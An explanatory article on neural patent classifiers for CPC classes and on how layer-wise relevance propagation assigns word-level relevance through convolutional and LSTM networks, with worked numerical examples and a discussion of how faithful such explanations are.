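# Explaining patent classifiers word by word: layer-wise relevance propagation and the question of faithfulness

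## What does a patent classifier do, and why explain its decisions?

A patent classifier is a program that assigns a patent application to one or more technical classes, such as ice cream machines or laser rangefinders, based on its text. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks trained on documents that people have already classified. They output a class and a probability but no reason for either. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the choice of class. It takes the score that the network computed for that class and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each word in the text has a share. This marks some words as evidence for the class and others as evidence against it. The marks often look sensible to a reader, but that alone does not show that the network relied on those words.

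### The classes and their uses

Patent offices sort applications into classes so that each one reaches an examiner who knows its field, and so that the examiner can search millions of older documents for prior art, meaning anything already public that bears on whether the invention is new. The older of the two main schemes is the International Patent Classification (IPC), which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains. The European Patent Office (EPO) and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) jointly developed the other, the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which extends the IPC with much finer divisions. The USPTO moved to the CPC on January 1, 2013, and 38 national and regional offices classify with it, according to the EPO's *New CPC text categoriser is powered by AI*.

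The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) traces one branch of the scheme from broad to narrow. Section A covers human necessities, class A23 covers the treatment of foods, and subclass A23G includes the preparation of ice cream. Group A23G 9/00 covers products for mixing ice cream, and subgroup A23G 9/086 covers machines that make it in batches using a rotating container that holds a coolant. A full code such as A23G 9/086 is a CPC symbol. The EPO counts over 250,000 symbols. USPTO's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Auto-Classification*, a set of slides for an international committee, gives the number as over 260,000, in a hierarchy with up to twelve levels of indentation.

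The total changes because the offices keep revising the scheme. The European Patent Office and USPTO's *CPC Notice of Changes 1792* (2025) deleted one symbol and added 31 in G06Q, the subclass for business data processing. Each revision leaves a classifier with classes that were not in its training data.

The USPTO adds a label, C* (pronounced "C-star"), to any symbol that represents something the applicant actually claims. The claims are the numbered sentences that define what the patent would protect, and a document may describe much more than it claims. Every application must have at least one starred symbol, which the office uses to route the application and set how much time the examiner gets. A wrong star can therefore send an application to the wrong examiner and allot the wrong amount of time. Later tools also use the classes. For example, the office's pilot of AI prior-art search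 takes the application's CPC classification as one of its inputs (IPWatchdog, *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline*, 2026).

USPTO director Squires (2026) testified that the office received about 475,233 new filings in fiscal year 2025 and had a backlog of 788,229 unexamined applications.

### From a claim to a class score

Suppose an applicant claims "an apparatus for producing a frozen confection, comprising a rotatable vessel that holds a cooling medium". (The claim and the numbers that follow are invented.) The classifier first splits the claim into words or pieces of words, called tokens. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, in a table. Training has adjusted these vectors so that words with similar uses tend to have similar numbers, so the vector for "confection" may be close to the one for "dessert".

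The vectors then pass through the hidden layers. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to it, for example one that replaces every negative result by zero. By the last hidden layer the network has condensed the whole text into one vector, and one further weighted sum per class turns that vector into the class scores, also called logits. Say the scores are 4.0 for A23G (ice cream), 2.0 for F25D (refrigerators) and 1.0 for B01F (mixing). The softmax function turns scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

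$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here it gives about 84% for ice cream, 11% for refrigerators and 4% for mixing. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so adding five to all three scores would not change them. A word that lowers the refrigerator score also raises the probability of ice cream, even if it has no effect on the ice cream score. This is a reason to explain the class score rather than the probability, as LRP usually does.

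Softmax suits single-label classification, where each document gets exactly one class, but patents rarely fit that. In May 2021 Matthew Such, who led the USPTO's patent product line, told the office's public advisory committee that documents typically carry a few to a dozen symbols (Such, 2021, *Patents artificial intelligence tools*). A multi-label classifier therefore converts each score separately, with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Our three scores then become 98%, 88% and 73%, and with a cut-off at 50% the application receives all three classes. Each class is now a separate decision to explain, and "cooling" may well count for refrigerators and against ice cream in the same sentence.

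The hidden layers come in three common designs:

- A convolutional network slides small filters over the text, each responding to a pattern within a window of a few neighbouring words, and often keeps only the strongest response of each filter. It is good at catching phrases such as "frozen confection" wherever they occur.
- A recurrent network processes the text one word at a time and carries a running summary from each word to the next. The most common variety, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates, numbers between zero and one that control how much of the summary to keep. A Bi-LSTM runs two of these, one forwards and one backwards.
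- A transformer processes all tokens together. In each layer it replaces the vector of every token by a weighted mixture of the vectors of the others, with weights (the "attention") that it computes from the vectors themselves. "Vessel" can thus take on something of "cooling" from the far end of the sentence.

In all three, a number in a late layer depends on many words jointly. Nothing in the network is labelled as the contribution of the word "confection", so an explanation method has to calculate it.

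### Why patents are hard to classify

Applicants may coin terms or stretch ordinary ones, and they often prefer the broadest wording that will survive examination. The claim above, for example, never mentions ice cream. Older networks map every word missing from their vocabulary to one shared "unknown" vector, so two very different coined terms get the same vector. Transformers usually split such a word into fragments that are in their vocabulary. An explanation then starts out as scores for the fragments, and someone has to decide how to combine them into a score for the word.

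Patents are also too long for common transformers to read in full. Pujari's doctoral thesis at Heidelberg University, *Neural Patent Classification beyond Title and Abstract*, puts the average patent at 12,500 tokens, while these models accept 512 or 4,096, which is about 4% or a third of the text. Words beyond the limit can never be marked in an explanation, however much they matter to a human classifier. Pujari also found that sentences and abstracts are often duplicated, and takes this as a reason to use the full text. Repetition makes explanation harder too. If "rotatable vessel" occurs thirty times, deleting one occurrence may change the model's output very little, even though the thirty together decide the class.

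The classes are also imbalanced, with many filings in some fields and almost none in others. Even if each of the 475,233 US filings in 2025 carried a dozen symbols, a generous estimate, the year's filings would supply only about 22 examples per symbol on average. A network can score well overall while ignoring the rare classes. Pujari's design uses one transformer with a separate output stage for each label and links these stages along the hierarchy, so that a rare subgroup can benefit from the larger number of examples for its parent. This design beat the comparison models most consistently on infrequent labels. According to Pujari, most earlier networks made no use of the hierarchy and often predicted labels at a single level.

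### What the patent offices use

The USPTO first built a tool in-house. In August, Such (2020) presented a prototype in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for patents* and listed as one of its merits that it considers all the text of a document with all CPC symbols. Assigning symbols turned out to be the harder part. The models produced a ranked list, and the USPTO acknowledged in its slides for the international committee that some of the output differed from the symbols already on the documents.

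Placing the stars went better. In November 2020 Such (2020), in *Patents artificial intelligence (AI) tools*, compared stars that the tool had placed with stars applied in practice:

| Who placed the stars | F1 score | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Symbols reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 76.13% | 76.58% | 75.68% | 33.33% | 64.77% | 1,141 |
| Existing practice | 78.00% | 76.95% | 79.08% | 23.71% | 65.96% | 1,228 |

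Precision is the share of placed stars that were right, and recall is the share of deserved stars that were placed. F1 combines the two. Specificity is the share of symbols not deserving a star that correctly went without one. At the committee's meeting, whose transcript the USPTO (2020) published, Such called the tool "very competitive" with past practice, which is fair on F1. But by the reviewers' standard, nearly a quarter of the stars applied in practice were wrong, and three quarters of the symbols that should have had no star had one. A network trained on labels like these can learn the mistakes too, and a user who sees an odd classification cannot tell from the class alone whether it comes from how the network processed the text or from a human habit in the labels.

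The office started placing stars automatically in December 2020, for a portion of new utility filings. In May 2021, Such reported results from monthly samples of 250 applications. Agreement on symbol and star together was 1.7% lower than in a control group, and agreement on the star when the symbol was right was 0.6% higher.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the USPTO had halted symbol assignment in the original tool because of performance, technical and maintenance problems, and had kept only the stars. The USPTO awarded a contract for a successor in October 2022 but had not released it by August 2024. The auditors put the cost of both versions at about $6.7 million. They also found that an early business case had set a target of "less than X%" of documents needing a correction to their stars, and that nobody had ever replaced the X with a number.

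Two accounts suggest that the tool offers some form of explanation. The National Law Review's *The USPTO's Patent Classification and Search Systems Have Jumped on the AI Bandwagon* (2021) says that the tool links specific subject matter in the application to each CPC code. Perez, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, cites a remark by Scott Beliveau, the office's acting chief data officer, that the system has indicators that give users insight into the AI's reasoning. Neither account describes how the office computes these links or indicators, so we can't assume they come from LRP. Nor does either account say whether anyone has checked that they reflect what the model used.

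Recent sources give little detail about the USPTO's classification tools. *USPTO Hour* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025) listed CPC auto-classification among the office's current AI tools in June 2025, but left open whether full symbol assignment had gone live. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*, officials at a public session on April 29, 2026 described classification as a long-standing use of machine learning and repeated that the office's AI systems must not be unexplained "black boxes". The USPTO has also continued to seek people to do some of the work. A notice summarised by Govly, a procurement site, sought experts to reclassify up to 320,000 documents a year, with a written rationale for each classification. It appears to be the notice listed in HigherGov's *USPTO Patent Reclassification Services*, which had a response deadline of July 7, 2026.

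The EPO's text categoriser for searchers accepts English, French or German text and returns suitable CPC symbols in a fraction of a second, each with its parents in the hierarchy. Users can set the confidence level they require and choose between main groups and subgroups, according to the European Patent Office's *New – AI-based CPC text categoriser*. The output the EPO describes is a list of symbols with a confidence level, with no indication of which words of the input produced them.

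### Who would use the marks

A word-level explanation fills that gap by giving each word a number. For the invented claim, the ice cream score of 4.0 might break down into 2.1 for "confection", 1.4 for "frozen", 0.7 for "vessel", −0.4 for "cooling" and 0.2 for everything else. Researchers have published word-level highlights for experimental patent classifiers.

A patent examiner would have the most immediate use for them. Primary examiners have a duty to review the original classification of an application personally, and an examiner who finds a star wrong can file a challenge to have it removed or another added. Marks on the claim could shorten that review, provided they help most when the tool is wrong. If the network starred a symbol because of a passing remark in the description, the marks have to show the remark. An explanation that lights up the sensible technical nouns whatever the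 network did would only talk the examiner into accepting the error. (Only 56% of the examiners who answered the auditors' survey knew that the office used AI to place stars at all, and 1,822 of 8,805 answered.)

An application's class influences who examines it and for how long, so the classifier affects applicants even though they do not see it. They need an explanation to be closer to a prediction that changing the highlighted words would change the class. Suppose the explanation highlights "cooling" and the applicant rewrites the claim without that word. If the network was responding to "vessel", the rewrite will not change the class and may narrow the claim.

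The marked words useful to a developer are often the ones that look wrong. For example, a network may have learned to associate a law firm's stock phrase with one class because the firm files mostly in one field. This shortcut can work well in testing but fail as soon as the firm takes on a client in another field. To catch it, the developer needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects what the prediction depended on, even if a less faithful one would look more plausible to a reader.

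## How does layer-wise relevance propagation turn a class score into word scores?

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so each product is already its input's contribution to the class score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as one of the main reasons why scientists use linear models so widely. A network with hidden layers has no single weight connecting a word to a class, but it consists of stacked weighted sums, and LRP splits each of them as if it were a small linear classifier.

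Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It gives each pixel a score for how much it counts for or against, say, the presence of a cat. Arras, Horn and colleagues were the first to apply it to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), using a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. In a text classifier, the numbers in the word vectors take the place of the pixels as inputs.

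### Conservation and the proportional rule

LRP gives every unit in every layer a number, its relevance $R$. The relevance of the output is the class score itself, $f_c$ for class $c$. Bach and colleagues required the relevance in each layer to add up to that score:

$$f_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d$$

Here $j$ runs over the units of one layer, $i$ over the units of the layer below, and $d$ over the inputs. This property is called conservation. A simple way to ensure it is to have each unit pass down exactly as much relevance as it received, divided among the units that feed it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares this flow to electric current, which enters and leaves a junction in equal amounts.

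An explanation can satisfy conservation and still be bad. Suppose a linear classifier computes 6 − 1 = 5. If we ignore the signs and divide the 5 in proportion to the size of the two contributions, we get 4.3 and 0.7. These add up to 5, but the input that lowered the score now appears to support it. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that many divisions satisfy conservation and that some of them are meaningless.

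The basic rule of LRP keeps the signs. It divides the relevance of a unit $j$ in proportion to what each lower unit $i$ contributed to its sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is the activation (the output) of the lower unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection, and $b_j$ is the bias, a constant that the upper unit adds to its sum. A lower unit usually feeds several upper ones, so its relevance is the sum of the portions it gets from them, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$.

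The rule does not include the non-linear function applied after the sum. That function affects the result only through the activations and $R_j$. LRP therefore needs no derivatives and works even for units with discontinuous activation functions.

### A network of three words

Consider a classifier with a vocabulary of three words, each represented by a single number instead of a vector: "polymer" is 2, "paper" is 1 and "water" is 1. (The numbers are invented.) It has two hidden units without biases. Both use the ReLU function, which replaces negative results by zero:

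$$h_1 = \max(0,\ \text{polymer} + \text{water}) = 3$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -\text{polymer} + 2\cdot\text{paper} + \text{water}) = 1$$

The score for the class Chemistry is $2h_1 - h_2 = 5$.

LRP starts with the class score of 5. The unit $h_1$ contributed 6 to it and $h_2$ contributed −1, so their relevances are 6 and −1. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among the words in proportion to their contributions. "Polymer" contributed 2 to $h_1$'s activation of 3 and "water" contributed 1, so they get 4 and 2. The contributions to $h_2$ were −2 from "polymer", 2 from "paper" and 1 from "water". These add up to 1, so multiplying them by the relevance of −1 gives 2, −2 and −1.

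| Word | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| polymer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| paper | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| water | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

"Paper" ends up with −2 although its only weight is positive, because that weight connects it to $h_2$, which lowers the Chemistry score. "Polymer" gains relevance through the same unit because its negative weight reduces $h_2$. "Water" feeds both units and ends up with a slightly positive score.

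Negative relevance means evidence against the class whose score LRP is dividing. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a newsgroup post that a network classified as medical. Words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" support the decision, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" have negative relevance because they relate to space. But a relevance of −2 for "paper" does not show that the word supports some other class. To find out how "paper" affected the Textiles score, we would have to run LRP again from that score.

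We can check the table by multiplying out the network's formula. With both hidden units active, $2h_1 - h_2$ simplifies to $3\cdot\text{polymer} - 2\cdot\text{paper} + \text{water}$, which gives 6, −2 and 1 again. (These are also the scores of gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the class score, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the general relation between the two methods.)

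The simplified formula changes when a unit switches off. If "polymer" were 4 instead of 2, the sum in $h_2$ would be −1 and the ReLU would turn it into zero. The Chemistry score would then be 10, with 8 for "polymer", 2 for "water" and nothing for "paper". The relevance of "paper" would change from −2 to 0 even though the word and its weights stayed the same, so a relevance score applies to a word only in one particular text.

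### The epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule

The proportional rule divides by $z_j$, which may be close to zero when the contributions cancel. If "water" were 0.01, the contributions to $h_2$ would be −2, 2 and 0.01. "Polymer" and "paper" would then get −200 and 200 times the relevance of the unit. To keep such portions within bounds, Bach and colleagues add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$ (and a plus sign if $z_j$ is zero). This is the epsilon rule:

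$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The sign matters because adding a positive constant to a negative sum would move the sum towards zero. Samek and colleagues give a simpler version without the sign.

The drawback is that every unit loses some relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the word scores in the example add up to 4.98 instead of 5, a negligible loss. With $\varepsilon = 1$, they are 3.3 for "polymer", −0.8 for "paper" and 0.8 for "water". About a third of the class score is lost, and "paper" loses more than half of its negative relevance. The unit $h_2$ loses proportionally more than $h_1$ because its activation is smaller, a damping effect that *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also describes.

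Both small and large values of $\varepsilon$ occur in practice. Arras and colleagues set it to 0.01 in their newsgroup classifier, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1 for the last layers of a network that classifies tissue images. Arras and colleagues also add an equal share of $\varepsilon$ to each numerator so that no relevance is lost. With this change, a very large $\varepsilon$ divides the relevance evenly among the inputs instead of reducing it to almost zero, as in the original version.

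The alpha-beta rule avoids the small denominators by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The plus sign keeps only positive values and the minus sign only negative ones, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their respective sums, including the bias. Raising $\beta$ gives more weight to negative contributions. The original paper puts a plus between the two fractions and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so a $\beta$ of 1 in this newer notation corresponds to −1 there.

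With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the negative contributions drop out. (Samek and colleagues note that in ReLU networks this setting coincides with deep Taylor decomposition, which derives relevance from calculus.) In the three-word network, $h_1$ now gets the whole 5 and $h_2$ gets nothing. "Polymer" ends up with 3.3, "water" with 1.7 and "paper" with 0. The scores still add up to 5, but they don't show that "paper" counted against Chemistry.

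Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ brings negative contributions back into the calculation, but relevance is then conserved only if every unit has contributions of both signs. The unit $h_1$ has only positive ones, so its negative fraction is zero divided by zero. Software that treats this as zero will pass down twice the relevance that $h_1$ received.

Researchers also mix the rules within one network. The tissue study uses the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), an overview by several of the method's developers, discusses the choice of rule for each layer as a separate topic. LRP can therefore give different word scores depending on the rules and constants, and anyone who wants to reproduce the scores needs to know both.

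### Where the bias goes

Trained networks usually have biases, and these create a problem for an explanation in terms of words, since a bias is the same for every text. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, put the options into one formula with a switch $\delta$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\,b_j}{N}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

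$N$ is the number of inputs to the unit. With $\delta = 1$ the rule spreads the bias's share of the relevance evenly over the inputs, and with $\delta = 0$ that share stays with the bias.

A hidden unit that reads the same three words with weights 1, 0 and 1 and has a bias of 3 has an activation of 2 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 6. Suppose its relevance is also 6, and ignore $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, "polymer" gets 2, "paper" gets 0 and "water" gets 1. The remaining 3 stays with the bias, so the word scores no longer add up to the class score. With $\delta = 1$, the words get 3, 1 and 2, which do add up to 6. But "paper" now has a relevance of 1 even though its weight is zero and its value has no effect on the activation. A word that contributed −0.5 to this unit would get a score of +0.5, so it would appear to have raised the activation when it had lowered it.

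It seems better to leave the bias its share of the relevance and report that share next to the word scores. Together they would still add up to the class score, and no word would get credit for a constant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) treats the bias as an extra input with an activation of 1, which makes its share easy to read off.

Studies differ in how they treat the bias. Arras and colleagues spread it in their newsgroup studies, but in the sentiment study they made $\delta = 0$ the default and gave the other setting a separate name. In *Unveiling Black-Boxes* (2023), Shajalal, Denef and colleagues used LRP to highlight words for patent classifiers with nine broad classes, such as Chemistry. They took their formula from the sentiment study but set $\delta = 1$, so their word scores include a share of the biases. The size of that share depends on the trained network.

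Negative biases have the opposite effect. If a unit has one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, its output is 0.75. The proportional rule without spreading gives the input a relevance of 1, which is more than the 0.75 being divided. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses this unit to compare the software packages innsight and innvestigate. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$, innsight returns 0.75 and innvestigate returns 1, probably because innvestigate includes the negative bias among the positive contributions, according to the paper. Two people who applied the same rule to the same network could therefore get different explanations without either making a mistake.

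### The score or the probability

Researchers who describe LRP mostly start from the class score before the softmax. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the output of the unit just before the softmax, and the gait study removes the softmax before running LRP. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer account of the newsgroup work, also begins with the unnormalised class score and sets the relevance of all other classes to zero. Shajalal and colleagues, whose patent networks end in a softmax layer, call the starting quantity simply the prediction score.

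For a single text, this choice may matter little. Every rule above multiplies by $R_j$, so starting from a probability of 0.95 instead of the score of 5 would shrink all the word scores by the same factor. "Polymer" would have 1.14, "paper" −0.38 and "water" 0.19. The choice matters more when we compare texts. A patent with a Chemistry score of 5 and another with a score of 10 may both have probabilities close to one, and word scores that add up to the probability would not show how much stronger the network's evidence for Chemistry was in the second patent.

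Interpreting a score of zero is a harder problem. Bach and colleagues assume that zero means complete uncertainty, so positive relevance moves the decision towards "yes" and negative relevance towards "no". Softmax input scores have no such zero point, because only the differences between them affect the resulting probabilities.

If we add a bias of 5 to every class score in the three-word example, the probabilities stay the same, but the Chemistry score rises to 10. With $\delta = 1$, LRP distributes the extra 5 among the hidden units, so $h_1$ gets 8.5 and $h_2$ gets 1.5, which changes the relevance of $h_2$ from negative to positive. Passing these down gives 2.7 for "polymer", 3 for "paper" and 4.3 for "water". "Paper" has changed from evidence against Chemistry to evidence for it, and "polymer" has dropped from first place to last. With $\delta = 0$, the bias absorbs the extra 5 and the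 words keep their scores of 6, −2 and 1. A bias this large is exaggerated, but the example gives a second reason to leave the bias out of the word scores.

### Back through a convolutional classifier

Real classifiers represent each word as a vector instead of a single number, and they have more layers. The best network in the newsgroup study uses a vector of 300 numbers for each word. Its 800 filters slide over the text, each covering two consecutive words at a time, so each filter computes 399 activations for a 400-word text. Max pooling keeps the largest activation from each filter, and one weighted sum per class turns these 800 values into class scores.

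LRP works backward through the same layers. It first divides the class score among the 800 filters in proportion to their contributions, just as it divided the 5 between $h_1$ and $h_2$. It then reaches the pooling layer, which has no weights. There, Arras and colleagues give all of a filter's relevance to the position with the largest activation.

Average pooling needs no special rule, because an average is a weighted sum with equal weights. Suppose a filter has a relevance of 6 and activations of 3, 2, 0 and 1 at four positions. Under average pooling, the positions get relevances of 3, 2, 0 and 1, and under max pooling they get 6, 0, 0 and 0. Bach and colleagues cover both cases with a family of generalised means, which raise each activation to a power $p$ before averaging. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and the result approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. At $p = 2$, the positions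 would get 3.9, 1.7, 0 and 0.4.

The pooling method makes a visible difference in patents, which often repeat phrases. One of Shajalal and colleagues' example claims, about a coating for paper, contains the words "soluble polymer" three times. A two-word filter with fixed word vectors computes the same activation at all three places. If that activation is the maximum, max pooling sends the relevance to only one of them, and which one depends on how the software breaks ties. The other two get nothing from this filter, although the network would have responded to them in the same way. Shajalal and colleagues' convolutional network uses average pooling, which gives equal activations equal shares of the relevance.

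The last step divides the relevance of each two-word window among the 600 numbers in its two word vectors. We can do this by hand if each vector has only two numbers. Suppose "soluble" is (1, −1), "polymer" is (2, 1), and the filter's weights are 1 and 2 for each word. "Soluble" then contributes 1 and −2, and "polymer" contributes 2 and 2, so the activation is 3. If the window's relevance is 6, the four numbers receive relevances of 2, −4, 4 and 4.

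A reader can't make use of a relevance for the second number in the vector of "soluble", so Arras and colleagues add up the relevances within each word:

$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

Here $t$ is the position of the word in the text and $i$ indexes the numbers in its vector. "Soluble" gets 2 − 4 = −2 and "polymer" gets 4 + 4 = 8, so the total is still 6. A word that isn't first or last in the text contributes to two windows and 800 filters, and its final score is the sum of its scores across all of them.

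Adding up the relevances inside a word preserves the total but loses some information. If those inside "soluble" had been 4 and −4, the word would have a score of zero, the same as a word the network ignored. A score near zero is therefore better read as "no net effect". Each occurrence of a word also gets its own score, so "polymer" may count strongly for Chemistry in one phrase and hardly at all in another. In a linear classifier that only counts words, every occurrence of a word has the same score.

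Recurrent networks, including the Bi-LSTMs that Shajalal and colleagues found most accurate for patents, also multiply activations by gates. The rules described so far don't cover a product of two activations.

### From numbers to colours

Most readers see the relevance scores as coloured words rather than numbers. Arras and colleagues use red for positive relevance, blue for negative and white for zero. They divide all the scores by the largest absolute value in the document, so the strongest word always has the full colour. Bach and colleagues did the same with pixels.

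Other conversions are possible, and they can give quite different pictures of the same explanation. The following table adds a fourth word to the example, "the", with a relevance of zero:

| Conversion | polymer | water | the | paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from LRP | 6 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Divide by the largest absolute value | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Set negative values to zero, then divide | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
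| Ignore the signs, then divide | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Stretch from lowest to highest onto 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first conversion keeps the signs and the proportions. Setting negative values to zero makes "paper" look as irrelevant as "the". Ignoring the signs makes "paper" look like better evidence for Chemistry than "water". Stretching the scores colors "the" light red, although it contributed nothing, and leaves "paper" white, as if it were neutral.

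Shajalal and colleagues highlight words only in red and state that relevance lies between 0 and 1. The rules they cite do not keep scores in that range, so some scores must have been changed or discarded after the propagation, but they do not describe that step. This omission matters for their paper-coating claim, which the network classified as Chemistry. Textiles, another of the nine classes, also covers paper, so we might expect the word "paper" to lower the Chemistry score. "Paper" is not among the words they list as most relevant, and we cannot tell from shades of red whether it lowered the score or had no effect.

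The first conversion already removes the scale. A text in which "polymer" has a relevance of 6 looks the same as one in which every relevance is a hundred times smaller. The colours for a class the network did not predict can be as vivid as those for the class it predicted, and one extreme word can make all the others look white. Arras and colleagues partly address this by printing the class and its score next to each coloured text. Also printing the relevance of the strongest word would let a reader estimate each word's relevance from its colour.

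## How is relevance passed back through a recurrent network?

In a Bi-LSTM, LRP applies the epsilon rule to the weighted sums, as in any other network. The products with gates need a separate rule, and the choice of that rule determines which words can receive any relevance.

### The memory cell

The running summary that an LSTM carries from word to word consists of two lists of numbers, the memory $c_t$ and the output $h_t$. Both start at zero. For each word vector $x_t$ the network computes:

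$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$

$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t$$

$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The first line gives the candidate, a new value that the network might store. It is the tanh of a weighted sum of the current word's vector and the previous output, so it lies between −1 and 1. The second line gives the input gate, which depends on the same two inputs but has its own weights and uses a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have the same form as the input gate, with their own weights. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

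The third line is the heart of the cell. The new memory is the part of the old memory that the forget gate lets through, plus the part of the candidate that the input gate lets through. Suppose the forget gate is 0.5, the old memory is 2, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 3. The new memory is then 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. (A real candidate cannot exceed 1, but 3 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

### Dividing a product

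The proportional rule works on the sum 1 + 3 = 4 because each term is a visible part of the result. The product 0.5 × 2 = 1 has no such parts. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so by that standard each factor is responsible for all of it, and the two shares add up to 2 instead of 1. Gradient × input has the same problem, because it assigns 1 to the gate and 1 to the old memory. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that near zero the two factors of a product matter only jointly.

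In their sentiment study, Arras and colleagues got around this by noting that the two factors have different jobs. One is always a gate, and the other, which we can call the signal, carries the content. Their rule gives the signal everything:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

The signal-take-all rule passes all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Suppose the new memory is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, where 0.5 and 1 are the gates, 2 is the old memory and 3 is the candidate. If the new memory has a relevance of 8, the proportional rule assigns 2 to the first term and 6 to the second. Signal-take-all then passes the 2 to the old memory and the 6 to the candidate.

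The gates still affect the result. If the forget gate had been 1, the new memory would have been 5. If each unit of memory adds two points to the class score, the new memory's relevance would have been 10, with 4 going to the old memory and 6 to the candidate. Halving the forget gate therefore halves the relevance of the old memory. Samek and colleagues describe a gate as a connection weight whose value changes from text to text, and LRP never gives relevance to weights. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), an independent comparison of explanation methods, uses the same rule.

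### Back through time

For a network that reads the text once, from left to right, LRP proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the class score among the numbers in the last output $h_T$, which feed an ordinary weighted sum.
2. It passes each share through the output gate to the memory $c_T$. The gate gets nothing.
3. It divides the relevance of the memory between the old memory and the candidate, as in the example.
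4. It divides the candidate's part between the current word's vector and the previous output $h_{t-1}$, using the epsilon rule.
5. It passes the share of $h_{t-1}$ into the previous memory, adds it to what that memory already received in step 3, and continues with the word before.

A word's score is the sum of the relevance assigned to the numbers in its vector. Because the memory and the output both start at zero, all the relevance has gone to the words by the time LRP reaches the beginning of the text, except what the biases and the epsilon rule have absorbed.

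Step 2 also passes through a tanh, where LRP leaves relevance unchanged. This is one reason LRP and gradient × input differ in an LSTM, although they agreed in the three-word ReLU network. A memory of 2 has a tanh of 0.96, but the slope there is only 0.07, so gradient × input would assign the memory only 0.14 of the 0.96, while LRP assigns it the full amount. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, correct earlier papers that had treated the two methods as equivalent in general.

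Suppose the old memory of 2 came from two earlier words. The first word put 2 into an empty memory. At the second word, a forget gate of 0.5 kept 1 of that, and the second word added 1. The old memory's relevance of 2 then splits evenly between them, so the three words end up with relevance of 1, 1 and 6. The first word put in twice as much as the second, but its contribution passed through one more forget gate.

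*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* derives the general formula under the simplifying assumption that a candidate depends only on the current word. Written for a single memory cell, it is:

$$R_t = \frac{R_{c_T}}{c_T}\; i_t g_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s$$

A word's relevance is the product of three factors. The first is the same for every word. The second is what the word added to the memory, with its sign. The third is the product of all later forget gates, which shrinks exponentially with the number of later words unless the gates are very close to 1. If all the gates are 0.99, a word 300 positions from the end keeps about 5% of its original share, and if they are 0.9, it keeps practically nothing.

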